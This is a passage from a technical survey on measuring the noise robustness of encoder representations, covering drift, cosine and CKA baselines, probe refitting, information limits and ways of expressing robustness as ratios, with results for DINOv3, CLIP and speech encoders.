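Arora and colleagues divide out the scale of the input as well as that of the output. For a mapping M, which can be one layer or several, they define noise sensitivity as

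ψ(M, x) = E[ ‖M(x + η‖x‖) − M(x)‖² / ‖M(x)‖² ],

where η is a random noise vector. Multiplying η by ‖x‖ makes the noise proportional to the input. If M is a matrix and η has independent standard normal entries, the trace argument used above gives exactly

ψ = ‖M‖²_F ‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖².

A matrix M that multiplies one direction by 10 and the 99 others by 1 has ‖M‖²_F = 199. The sensitivity is 1.99 for an input along the amplified direction and 199 for an input along any of the others. Noise spreads over all 100 directions, so M reduces the relative effect of noise only for inputs with a large component along the amplified direction.

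Arora and colleagues injected Gaussian noise into layers of VGG-19, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The noise vector was 10 per cent as long as the layer's input, and its relative effect shrank rapidly in later layers. They wanted to explain why trained networks compress well and work on new data, so their results are evidence about noise inside a network, not noise in photographs. Their measure, ψ, also has two drawbacks for comparing encoders. A large constant offset lowers ψ just as it lowers τ, and the score for a set of inputs is the maximum over the set, so one unusual photograph can determine it.

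### Cosine similarity and the baseline for unrelated inputs

Cosine similarity measures the angle between the clean and noisy vectors:

cos = f(x)·f(x + ε) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x + ε)‖).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It does not depend on their lengths, which suits systems that compare only directions but can mislead for a linear probe. Suppose the dog-or-cat probe has w·f(x) = 3 and b = −1. If noise shrinks f(x) to a tenth of its length without changing its direction, the cosine similarity is still 1, but w·f(x) + b falls from 2 to −0.7 and the probe's answer changes.

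A larger problem is that unrelated photographs may already have a high cosine. Suppose noisy and clean versions have an average cosine of 0.95 under encoder A and 0.80 under encoder B, while two different clean photographs average 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. With c for the clean–noisy cosine and b for the baseline between unrelated inputs, the corrected score is

(c − b) / (1 − b).

The corrected score is 0.05/0.10 = 0.50 for A and 0.70/0.90 = 0.78 for B, so B now ranks first. Two vectors of length 1 have a squared distance of 2(1 − cos), so one minus the corrected score is the squared normalised drift of the unit-length vectors. The root-mean-square normalised drifts are 0.71 for A and 0.47 for B.

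Encoder A may be even worse than 0.50 suggests. If the unit vectors for unrelated photographs have an average cosine of 0.9, their average vector has a length of √0.9, or about 0.95. An encoder that sent every noisy photograph in the direction of this average would have an average clean–noisy cosine of about 0.95 without retaining anything about the individual photograph. A second baseline can detect this by comparing each clean photograph with the noisy version of a different one. If that cosine is also 0.95, pairing the photographs correctly makes no difference, and the similarity comes entirely from what all photographs share.

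### Can the noisy version find its original?

Retrieval replaces the distance with a yes-or-no question. The researcher stores the representations of N clean photographs, encodes a noisy copy of each, and counts how often the nearest stored vector belongs to the same photograph:

retrieval accuracy = share of i for which f(xᵢ) is the closest of f(x₁), …, f(x_N) to f(xᵢ + ε).

Random guessing is correct 1/N of the time. Rescaling the whole representation or adding a constant vector to it doesn't change which vector is nearest, but stretching one coordinate can.

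Let δ be the movement caused by noise and d the vector from the correct clean representation to a competitor. The competitor becomes closer to the noisy representation than the correct one is only when δ·d > ‖d‖²/2, that is, when the component of the movement towards the competitor exceeds half the distance to it. In a space with many dimensions, a long movement in a random direction makes little progress towards any particular competitor. Suppose a representation has 1,000 coordinates, all photographs are about equally far apart, and noise moves each vector five times that distance in a random direction. The normalised drift is 5, yet retrieval succeeds about 96 per cent of the time against 100 competitors and about 72 per cent of the time against 10,000. A retrieval score therefore can't be interpreted without N, and two encoders can be compared fairly only on the same stored photographs.

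Finding the exact photograph can also be a harder test than the task requires. If the collection contains several nearly identical photographs of the same dog, mistaking one for another counts as an error but does not affect a dog-or-cat classifier.

A milder version compares groups of neighbours. Tonmoy (2026), in *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, finds the k nearest neighbours of each input before and after a change to the encoder, and averages

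|N_k(before) ∩ N_k(after)| / k.

For input noise, "before" and "after" would be the clean and noisy vectors, each compared with the same set of other clean photographs. A score of 1 means that both vectors have the same neighbours. The score depends on which photographs are in the set, so scores from different sets are not comparable.

### Comparing the geometry of whole sets

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing neural networks, looks at all the photographs together. Stack the clean vectors as the n rows of a matrix X and the noisy ones as the rows of Y. The tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ contain the inner product of every pair of photographs. Centring them with H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones, gives K̄ = HKH and L̄ = HLH, and

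CKA = ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ / (‖K̄‖_F ‖L̄‖_F).

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables, so CKA is the cosine between the tables. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a table of distances between the representations of clean inputs with the same table for noisy inputs. A common choice of distance is Dᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)). The score is the Spearman correlation between the entries above the diagonal in the two tables. With 1,000 photographs, each table has 499,500 of these entries. Because Spearman correlation uses only ranks, noise can compress all the distances without lowering the score, as long as it preserves their order.

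Both measures can miss movement that affects an existing probe. CKA is 1 if noise rotates the whole set of vectors, shifts every vector by the same offset, or shrinks the set uniformly around its average. A probe fitted on clean vectors may fail in each case. These measures therefore show whether the noisy set has kept its internal arrangement, but not whether each noisy vector has stayed near its clean position.

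CKA also gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 100, perhaps from overall brightness, and 20 others have a variance of 1 each. If noise leaves the first intact and replaces the others with random values of the same variance, CKA is still 100²/(100² + 20) = 0.998. Conversely, CKA can fall sharply when only the strongest direction is lost. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) removed that direction from synthetic data in which the variance of the i-th direction was proportional to 1/i², and linear CKA fell from 1.0 to 0.27.

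Like cosine similarity, CKA has a baseline above zero for unrelated inputs. With few photographs and many dimensions, centred vectors are nearly perpendicular, so both tables are large on the diagonal and small elsewhere, whatever the photographs contain. For n photographs and independent Gaussian vectors with d equally variable coordinates, the usual CKA estimate averages about d/(d + n). With 1,000 photographs, this is 0.28 for a 384-coordinate encoder and 0.67 for a 2,048-coordinate one. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that, for a fixed number of inputs, the estimate approaches 1 as width grows, regardless of the true alignment.

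Real representations seldom vary equally in all coordinates, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ties the baseline to effective dimension rather than width. One measure of effective dimension is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal directions. Substituting it for d gives a rough baseline for Gaussian data. Raju reports an average participation ratio of about 52 for vision models on CIFAR-10, and 99 for the DINOv2 family. The baselines would be 0.05 and 0.09 with 1,000 images, but 0.34 and 0.50 with 100. Noise that spreads vectors over more directions can raise the baseline while the real similarity falls.

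We can measure the baseline directly by shuffling the noisy vectors among the photographs and recomputing CKA many times. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses such permutations to remove the baseline. Another option is a debiased estimator of CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* tested it on language models and found that its average over shuffled pairings was consistent with zero.

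Even a well-estimated CKA score is hard to translate into lost accuracy. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes work in which researchers altered several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, with almost no effect on how similarly the networks behaved. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that 90 per cent of anything has been preserved. Switching to another measure does not solve this problem, because there is no agreed ground truth to check it against. To benchmark 24 similarity measures in *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) had to define similarity in six ways, such as by differences in predictions or by the amount of augmentation in training.

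### The "Geometric Stability" preprint

The title of Raju's preprint suggests that it directly addresses how robust a representation's geometry is. The first version, from January 2026, presents stability and similarity as separate properties. Its abstract gives a correlation between them of about 0.01 across 2,463 encoder configurations, but the corresponding table gives −0.01, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.06 to 0.03.

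Raju measures stability by randomly dividing the coordinates of a representation into two halves, using each half to compute a table of cosine distances between inputs, and taking the Spearman correlation between the two tables. The score is the average over 30 such divisions. Similarity is the CKA between a representation and a reference. Neither quantity measures a response to noisy photographs. The perturbations were mostly changes to finished representations, such as random projection, selection of coordinates, added noise, and compression by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, so many of the 2,463 configurations are altered copies of the same representation. Only 448 came from language, vision, audio and video models. The other 2,015 came from neural recordings, protein sequences and molecular data.

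The near-zero correlation comes from mixing groups with opposite trends. In a revised version, the correlation is +0.75 for 1,278 configurations with alterations other than PCA, +0.33 for 237 natural encoders, and −0.47 for 948 PCA-compressed ones. A different mix of these groups would have given a different overall correlation, and the revised version does not treat the pooled value as evidence that the two properties are distinct.

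The negative trend under PCA has much to do with how the score treats coordinates. If an encoder stores every feature twice, with one copy in each half of the representation, the halves agree perfectly. A rotation can put the sums of the copies in one half and their differences, which are all zero, in the other. The second half is then empty, although the distances between photographs have not changed. PCA also rotates the coordinates. When Raju kept 300 principal components of vision representations, CKA with the original was 0.972, while the stability score fell from 0.732 to −0.136. This drop matters if coordinates will be deleted or sampled, but it need not matter for a probe that uses all of them.

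The score does respond to noise in some cases. On synthetic representations with known signal-to-noise ratios, it ranked them by that ratio almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997. But when noise is added to a photograph, the encoder can move both halves in the same way, so their geometries may still match even when badly distorted.

In the revision, Raju tested directly whether stability protects against image corruption, estimating how much less useful the features of 170 vision models became for classification on the harshest corruptions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If stability were protective, it would correlate negatively with this loss. After adjustment for performance on clean images, the correlation was −0.03 on CIFAR-100 and +0.26 on CIFAR-10, where more stable models tended to lose more. This is fairly strong evidence against using the stability score as a substitute for a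 noise test. The preprint does support the narrower result that agreement between halves of a representation and similarity to a reference can change independently.

### Equal drift, unequal loss

Moving a representation perpendicular to a probe's weights does not change the probe's output, so two encoders can drift equally and lose very different amounts of accuracy. Tonmoy tried to show this with real systems by changing E5, a text encoder for search, in several ways and comparing the resulting geometry with the loss in search quality. The changes included further training on matching queries to passages, the kind of task E5 had originally learned, training to fill in masked words, and adding Gaussian noise to the encoder's weights.

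| Change to E5 | Neighbour overlap | CKA | Change on MS MARCO, points | Change on NFCorpus, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching queries to passages | 0.597 | 0.884 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Gaussian noise in the weights | 0.570 | 0.880 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Masked words, Wikipedia text | 0.479 | 0.820 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Masked words, MS MARCO text | 0.434 | 0.807 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

MS MARCO and NFCorpus are search benchmarks, scored on the quality of the top ten results. Tonmoy emphasises the contrast between the first row and the masked-word rows, but the masked-word encoders also moved further, which may explain some of their extra loss. The first two rows are a closer comparison because their overlap and CKA are almost equal. Of these two encoders, the one with noisy weights lost nearly five times as much as the other on NFCorpus and slightly less on MS MARCO. Which one loses more therefore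 depends on the benchmark, and neither overlap nor CKA could have shown this.

A second experiment used BERT, an older text encoder trained to fill in masked words. More of the same training left a neighbour overlap of 0.836 and improved the NFCorpus score by 1.2 points. Training it to match queries to passages moved the representation much further, leaving an overlap of 0.321, and improved the score by 16 points.

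Tonmoy changed the encoders and kept the text clean, so these results do not show how often the same mismatch occurs under input noise. Training can move a representation in a useful direction, whereas random noise in a photograph adds no information about the dog. A closer test would be to choose noise levels at which two image encoders have the same normalised drift, then compare their probe accuracy.

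## Measuring how much useful information survives

To find out whether a noisy photograph's vector is still useful, a researcher has to choose a task, such as telling dogs from cats, and score how well a simple program, called a probe, performs it from the vector alone. This requires labels, which measuring drift does not. Even for the same encoder, a probe fitted on clean representations can score very differently from one fitted on noisy ones.

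### Accuracy, nearest neighbours and R²

Linear-probe accuracy is the share of test photographs that the probe classifies correctly. Unlike drift, it does not depend on the scale of the representation, as long as the researcher fits the probe without penalising large weights.

Nearest-neighbour accuracy needs no fitting. The researcher stores the representations of labelled clean photographs, finds the k closest to the representation of each noisy photograph, and predicts the most common class among them. If the five nearest neighbours are three dogs and two cats, the predicted class is dog. A neighbour showing a different dog counts as correct, which makes this an easier test than finding the original photograph. The score depends on distances, so an encoder that does well with a linear probe but badly with nearest neighbours may hold its class information in directions where the vectors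 vary little.

Some tasks ask for a quantity instead of a class, such as the position of a robot arm. If a simulator supplies the true value s, the probe is a linear regression that returns an estimate ŝ, and the usual score is the coefficient of determination,

R² = 1 − Σ(sᵢ − ŝᵢ)² / Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²,

where s̄ is the average of the true values. R² is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Huang, for example, fits linear probes in a simulated system with a distracting "noisy TV".

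An R² averaged over several quantities can hide poor predictions of one of them. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) tested encoders on scenes in which one object was unlike anything in the training data. Predictions about the familiar objects hardly changed, but those about the unfamiliar one could be badly wrong.

A high R² can also result from a coincidence in the data. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots from images and instructions, describes a probe meant to locate the target object. If a red mug was the only target in the training data, the probe may output the mug's position every time. The paper therefore uses a stricter test, called strong decodability, in which the inputs are altered so that the correct answer changes, and the same probe has to work on them without retraining.

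### Keeping the probe or refitting it

Both ways of testing a probe under noise start with the same frozen encoder and labelled photographs divided into training, validation and test sets. For a clean-fitted probe, the researcher encodes the clean training photographs, fits the probe, and chooses its settings on clean validation photographs. The researcher then adds noise to the test photographs, encodes them and scores the probe's answers. This shows whether a system built on clean data would still work when deployed in noisy conditions.

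To refit the probe, the researcher also adds noise at the same σ to the training and validation photographs, trains a new probe on their representations, and scores it on the same noisy test photographs as before. The encoder does not change. The score shows whether the representation still contains the information in a form that a linear probe can use.

A simple case shows how far the two scores can differ. Let a hidden quantity s have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the clean representation be s itself. Noise in the input adds an independent error with mean 0 and variance v to the representation. Both probes receive this same noisy value. The clean-fitted probe returns it unchanged, which gives R² = 1 − v. The refitted probe divides it by 1 + v, which gives R² = 1/(1 + v). At v = 1 the scores are 0 and 0.5, and at v = 4 they are −3 and 0.2.

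Noise can also move the vectors closer together. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Bao and colleagues that corruption shrinks the variance of CLIP representations, both within and between classes. This may leave a boundary fitted to clean vectors in the wrong place, and refitting the probe to the noisy vectors moves the boundary.

Another option is to keep the probe and move the noisy vectors back towards the clean ones. Yang, Li and Chen (2023), in *Stable and Causal Inference for Discriminative Self-supervised Deep Visual Representations*, argue that joint-embedding training makes an encoder ignore the kinds of change it saw in its training views, but that a new kind of change, such as a different background or camera angle, shifts the representation. They use controlled synthetic images to learn a linear transformation to undo the shift, without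 retraining the encoder. For noise, the simplest version subtracts the difference between the average noisy vector and the average clean one from each noisy vector, which needs no labels.

Direct comparisons of the two kinds of probe under noise support the distinction. *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026) trained two types of small network on clean CIFAR-10 photographs. Both were modelled on the branches of nerve cells, but they combined their inputs differently. The tests included Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3. In both types of network, refitted probes predicted the class better than clean-fitted ones.

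The choice of probe can also determine whether two encoders look different. In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a plane. The digit always matched the photograph's class in training but was paired with it at random in the test. With a probe fitted on the training images, an encoder trained by SimSiam correctly identified about 52 per cent of the photographs and a supervised encoder about 51 per cent, both close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With a probe refitted on randomly paired images, SimSiam's encoder reached 87.8 per cent and the supervised one 51.5 per cent. This test broke a correlation rather than adding noise, but a probe fitted on clean data could hide the same kind of difference under noise.

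Refitting can fail for reasons unrelated to the encoder. With ten classes and 2,048 coordinates, a probe has 20,490 parameters, so a few hundred noisy photographs may be too few to fit it, and the low score could be mistaken for lost information. Plotting accuracy against the number of training photographs shows whether more data would help. All noisy copies of a photograph must be in the same set, either training or test, or the probe can score well by memorising photographs. If the refitted probe does clearly worse than the clean-fitted one, that suggests a bad fit, because refitting could have produced the clean-fitted weights.

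Fitting a separate probe for each σ also gives the probes an advantage, because each is tuned to a known noise strength. If a deployed system will encounter several noise levels, a single probe fitted on a mixture of them gives a more realistic estimate of what refitting would achieve.

### What each gap means

Suppose a test has ten equally common classes, so guessing gets 10 per cent right. At a certain noise level, a probe fitted to encoder A's output on clean photographs gets 40 per cent, and one refitted on noisy photographs gets 65 per cent. The best network that anyone has trained directly on noisy photographs, without using encoder A, gets 75 per cent.

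A system built on clean photographs would be right 40 per cent of the time, 30 points better than guessing. Fitting a new probe on labelled noisy photographs would raise this to 65 per cent without retraining the encoder. The extra 25 points come from information that the encoder preserved but the clean-fitted probe could not use.

The 10 points between 65 and 75 show that the noisy photographs contain information that a linear probe can't get from encoder A. The encoder may have discarded this information, or may represent it in a way that doesn't let flat boundaries separate the classes. Fitting a small neural network to the same noisy representations can help show which. If the network reaches 71 per cent, the information behind 6 of the 10 points was present in a nonlinear form. The information behind the other 4 may be lost or may need a more capable probe.

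Researchers disagree about how capable a probe should be. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a more expressive probe can better estimate whether information is present, while a linear probe tests only whether it is linearly readable. But a more expressive probe can also perform computation that the encoder did not. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats its results as relative to the decoder and compares them with results for encoders with random weights. If the small neural network scores 60 per cent on a random-weight version of encoder A, training the encoder added only 11 points to the 71 per cent it scores on the trained version.

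Noise accounts for only part of the 25-point gap between 75 and 100 per cent. If the same kind of network reaches 90 per cent when trained and tested on clean photographs, 10 of those points are missing even without noise. The other 15 combine what the noise destroyed with what the network failed to learn from noisy data.

The ranking of two encoders can reverse between the two kinds of probe. Suppose encoder B gets 50 per cent with its clean-fitted probe and 55 with a refitted one. B is better if nobody will adjust the system, and A is better if labelled noisy photographs are available for refitting the probe. Calling either encoder "more robust" is therefore ambiguous unless the kind of probe is specified.

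### What no encoder can recover

An encoder sees only the noisy photograph. The class Y gives rise to a clean photograph X, noise turns X into X̃, and the encoder turns X̃ into a representation Z = f(X̃). The data processing inequality says that

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X̃) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The proof writes the information that X̃ and Z together give about Y in two ways:

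I(Y; X̃) + I(Y; Z | X̃) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; X̃ | Z).

The encoder computes Z from X̃ alone, so Z adds no information about Y once X̃ is known, and the second term is zero. The last term can't be negative, so I(Y; Z) can't exceed I(Y; X̃). By the same argument, the noisy photograph can't carry more information about Y than the clean one.

The same limit applies to accuracy. Applying a classifier g to the representation Z = f(X̃) is one way of classifying the noisy photograph X̃, so the best accuracy possible from Z can't exceed the best possible from X̃. Removing the noise before encoding doesn't raise this limit. A denoiser that restores a dog's missing ear uses what it learned from other dogs, and the best possible classifier of noisy photographs already uses that knowledge.

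The inequality limits how much information a layer can contain, but not how easily a probe can extract it. In the five-layer networks of *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, probes identified the class more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones. Each layer received input only from the layer before it, so the later layers could not have contained more information about the class, but they represented it in a form that the probes could use more easily.

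For simulated data, one can sometimes calculate the limit exactly. Suppose each of d pixels equals the same hidden quantity s plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², where s is Gaussian with variance 1. Averaging the pixels reduces the noise variance to σ²/d, so the highest possible R² is 1/(1 + σ²/d). With 100 pixels and σ = 10, the limit is 0.5. An encoder whose refitted probe reaches 0.45 has therefore kept nearly all the recoverable information, although 0.45 looks poor on its own.

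The limit on accuracy depends on the task as well as the noise. If the input is one of two known pictures, equally likely and a distance D apart in pixel space, the best accuracy under unclipped Gaussian noise is Φ(D/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 84 per cent for D = 2σ and 69 per cent for D = σ. If the dog photograph and a particular cat photograph differ by 0.35 per colour value (root mean square), D is about 136, so the two can be told apart almost perfectly even at σ = 10. Telling any dog from any cat is much harder because the possible photographs are not known in advance, and no formula gives the limit for that task.

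For natural photographs, researchers usually estimate the limit by training a strong network directly on noisy inputs. In the example, this gives a lower bound of 75 per cent, but the true limit could be 80 or 90. Researchers can try to raise the bound by enlarging the network, adding training data and drawing fresh noise on each pass until accuracy stops rising. People's accuracy on the same pictures is another lower bound.

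The score of a single network trained directly on noisy data can be far below the limit. In the MNIST demonstration by Lu and colleagues, training on clean digits before noisy ones raised the score by 18.5 points at the same noise level. Treating the lower score as the limit would have wrongly attributed that gap to the noise.

A speech recogniser trained on clean speech can leave much of the useful information in noisy audio unused. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) adapted Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to Javanese and Sundanese. It measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. On speech with a low signal-to-noise ratio, Whisper Large-v3 had a word error rate of 79.91 per cent after training on clean speech. Training with added noise or with parts of the audio masked reduced this to 41.37 per cent. Nearly half of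 the original errors were therefore avoidable with the same noise.

### Reading the noise from the representation

A nuisance probe tests how well the noise or distractor can be predicted from the representation. To build one for grain, a researcher adds noise at a randomly chosen σ to each photograph, encodes the noisy photographs and fits a regression that predicts σ from the encodings. The score is the regression's R² on held-out photographs. For a television playing behind a robot arm, the target would be what the television shows, and for speech it could be the type of background sound.

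The noise level must be independent of the class. If the dog photographs are grainier than the cat photographs, the probe can estimate σ from features that distinguish dogs from cats. Clipping also lowers the contrast of noisy photographs, so the probe may be using contrast instead of grain. Fitting the same probe to an encoder with random weights shows how much of the score can be achieved without training the encoder.

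The nuisance probe's score only makes sense beside a task score. The constant encoder's output contains no information about the input, so both probes fail. An encoder with separate coordinates for "dog" and "graininess" scores well on both, and the noise information it keeps need not harm the task. A high nuisance score with a low task score is more worrying, because the encoder has kept information about the noise but lost the image content that the task needs.

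*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) uses synthetic data to show when a decodable nuisance affects the task. It builds 256-coordinate representations as x = Tu + Nv + ε, where T is the task label, N is the nuisance, u and v are unit vectors, and ε is noise. Adding or subtracting v changes only the nuisance, so any resulting change in a task probe's score is due to the nuisance.

The task probe can come to respond to the nuisance because T and N tend to agree in the training data or because u and v overlap. With u and v perpendicular, the response rose from about 0 when T and N agreed half the time in training to about 0.75 when they agreed 90 per cent of the time. With T and N unrelated in training, the response grew by 0.83 to 0.87 across the overlaps tested. The standard probes' success at reading T changed by at most 0.03 over the same range, so task accuracy alone would have given almost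 no sign of the problem.

The effect was large in this synthetic data because the signal was weak. With language-model representations of CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews and edited versions of them, probes predicted the target far better, and logistic probes captured much less of the overlap. The size of the effect in the synthetic data is therefore a poor guide to its size in real text encoders.

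Some evidence suggests that image encoders retain this kind of nuisance information. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* cites a finding by Ramos and colleagues that visual features systematically encode how an image was taken and processed, and that these traces can dominate predictions about its content.

### How current encoders do under noise

In 2023, Chhipa and colleagues compared six self-supervised methods using probes fitted on clean data. At low severities of ImageNet-C, the methods formed three groups, with SwAV and DINO best, BYOL and Barlow Twins next, and SimCLR and SimSiam last. At the highest severity, all had similar, high error rates. The methods' average corruption errors ranged from 70.5 to 76.0.

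Encoders released since then do far better. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a self-supervised encoder with 7 billion parameters and compares it with other large encoders. Each encoder is tested with a linear classifier trained on clean ImageNet photographs, and the ImageNet-C score combines results from all the corruption types.

| Encoder | Trained on | Clean accuracy, % | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
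|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | Images and text | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | Images and text | 87.9 | 33.0 |
| Franca | Images | 84.8 | 40.0 |

PEcore and SigLIP 2 differ by only 0.2 points on clean photographs but by 7.3 on corrupted ones. Size does not explain the ranking, since EVA-CLIP, with 18 billion parameters, does worse than the much smaller DINOv2. The improvement since 2023 is too large to come from details of scoring, but it can't be credited to the training methods alone, because the newer encoders are also far larger than the ResNet-50 that Chhipa and colleagues used and had more training data and larger input images. Because the probes were fitted on clean photographs, we can't tell from the table whether SigLIP 2 lost more information than DINOv3 or whether its vectors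 merely moved away from the positions the probe was fitted to.

Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 ready-made vision models on ImageNet with Gaussian noise alone. These are whole trained classifiers, so the results are less direct evidence about frozen representations. Among models with the same architecture, noise lowered accuracy from 85.1 to 74.5 per cent for a supervised model and from 85.3 to 67.1 per cent for one based on OpenAI's CLIP.

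Kim and colleagues attribute CLIP's weakness mainly to input normalisation, which divides colour values by about 0.27 for CLIP and by 0.5 for the supervised models. To test this, they fine-tuned models on photographs of pets. OpenAI's CLIP model reached 70.2 per cent accuracy on noisy test photographs with its usual normalisation constants and 77.3 per cent with the supervised models' constants. A supervised model trained on a larger version of ImageNet reached 92.6 per cent with the same constants, so the change closed about a third of the gap. For a CLIP model trained on LAION data, the change raised accuracy from 54.0 to 75.6 per cent, closing more than half of the gap.

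The constants clearly matter for CLIP, but they are not the whole explanation. The theoretical argument is also incomplete. It shows that dividing by a smaller number can amplify the effect of noise by up to 1.91 times, but the division also amplifies the picture, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. The benefit of the larger constant therefore depends on how the network responds to lower-contrast inputs.

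A CLIP-type model can be accurate on clean images and still fail on noisy ones. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN by comparing each image's representation with those of written class descriptions, without fitting a probe. On a task that involved recognising people, ALIGN had the highest accuracy on clean images but fell almost to chance with minimal noise, while CLIP and SigLIP remained robust.

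Adapting the encoder to a task can make noise much less damaging. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) trained DINOv3 to find edited regions in photographs by adding small trainable weight matrices to its encoder. The model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed regions and false alarms, fell only from 0.907 to 0.892 at the strongest Gaussian noise tested. We can infer little from this about how a frozen DINOv3 would handle noise, because the training changed what the encoder computes.

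*Joint Learning using Mixture-of-Expert-Based Representation for Speech Enhancement and Robust Emotion Recognition* (2025) compared three self-supervised speech encoders, each paired with an identical emotion classifier trained on clean recordings. The scores are F1 averaged over the emotions.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 0.422 | 0.502 | 0.555 |
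| 5 dB | 0.303 | 0.406 | 0.506 |
| 0 dB | 0.191 | 0.311 | 0.410 |
| −5 dB | 0.136 | 0.233 | 0.287 |

WavLM was best at every level, but its original training included noisy and overlapping speech, so its lead may come from that exposure rather than from any other feature of the method.

In *Quieter Than the Room*, Kovalev and Manocha (2026) tested eight frozen encoders from the HuBERT, WavLM, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper families. They trained task-specific heads on clean recordings to recognise the intent of a command, the speaker's emotion, the speaker's identity and the words spoken. Then they added white noise or one of six recorded sounds, such as church bells or a hand saw, throughout a recording, only during speech or only in pauses.

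The damage depended heavily on the task and on when the sound occurred. Sounds confined to speech or to pauses caused average losses of less than one point on every task at 40 dB or quieter. At 20 dB, sounds that were active most of the time raised the word error rate by 5.6 points during speech and 0.5 points in pauses. Emotion recognition was more fragile, and its accuracy fell by 9 to 13 points on every encoder when the most damaging of these sounds ran through the whole recording at about the level of the existing background noise.

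These experiments also come close to testing whether noisy inputs that cause equal drift can cause unequal task loss. When sounds ran through whole recordings, those that caused more drift also tended to cause more task loss, with average rank correlations of 0.81 at 20 dB and 0.88 at 0 dB. But at 30 dB, moving a sound from speech into pauses nearly always increased the drift, yet usually reduced the loss on every task except emotion recognition. Kovalev and Manocha suggest that a head may respond weakly to a large change if the change is nearly perpendicular to the head's weights. They did not measure those angles, so this explanation is untested.

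## Turning scores into ratios between methods

Every encoder in a comparison has a clean score and a score at each noise level. Researchers often summarize these scores with a claim such as "A is twice as robust as B", but that claim could refer to any of several ratios, which can differ even when they are computed from the same scores.

### Five ratios from four scores

Suppose a test has ten equally common classes, so guessing gets 10 per cent right. At noise level σ, encoder A's accuracy falls from 80 to 40 per cent and encoder B's falls from 60 to 30. In the table, a(0) is clean accuracy, a(σ) is noisy accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing. Retention has one value per encoder, and for all the other ratios a value above 1 favours A.

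| Ratio | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | a(σ) / a(0) | 0.50 for A, 0.50 for B |
| Robustness ratio for accuracy | a_A(σ) / a_B(σ) | 1.33 |
| Robustness ratio for errors | (1 − a_B(σ)) / (1 − a_A(σ)) | 1.17 |
| Ratio of drops | (a_B(0) − a_B(σ)) / (a_A(0) − a_A(σ)) | 0.75 |
| Chance-corrected ratio | (a_A(σ) − c) / (a_B(σ) − c) | 1.50 |

Retention makes the encoders look equally robust, the ratio of drops favours B, and the other three ratios favour A. Someone choosing an encoder for noisy photographs needs only the noisy accuracies. Someone asking what the noise did to each encoder also needs the clean ones. The two views are connected by

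a_A(σ) / a_B(σ) = [a_A(0) / a_B(0)] × [retention of A / retention of B].

In the example this is 1.33 × 1.00, so A had its whole advantage before anyone added noise.

Accuracy and error rate give very different ratios near the ends of the scale. If A gets 98 per cent right and B gets 96, A's accuracy is only 1.02 times B's, but B makes twice as many errors. If A gets 4 per cent right and B gets 2, A's accuracy is twice B's, but their error rates differ by only about 2 per cent. "Twice as robust" is therefore hard to interpret unless the author says which score the ratio uses.

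A drop can also be expressed in percentage points or as a fraction of the clean score. The fractional, or relative, drop is 1 minus retention. Both encoders lost half their clean accuracy, so the ratio of their relative drops is 1.00, but the ratio of their drops in percentage points is 0.75.

Retention makes weak encoders look more robust than they are. An encoder that starts at chance, such as the constant encoder, has a retention of 1, and one that starts slightly above chance has a retention near 1. If encoder C's score falls from 12 to 10.5 per cent, its retention is 0.88, compared with 0.50 for A. Subtracting the chance score c, here 10 points, from every score changes C's retention to 0.5/2 = 0.25 and A's to 30/70 = 0.43. If the classes are not equally common, c should be the share of the most common class, because always predicting that class gives that score.

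### Dividing by AlexNet's errors

For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich use ratios of errors and of drops, with AlexNet as the fixed opponent. Let E(s, c) be a classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s. Its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c),

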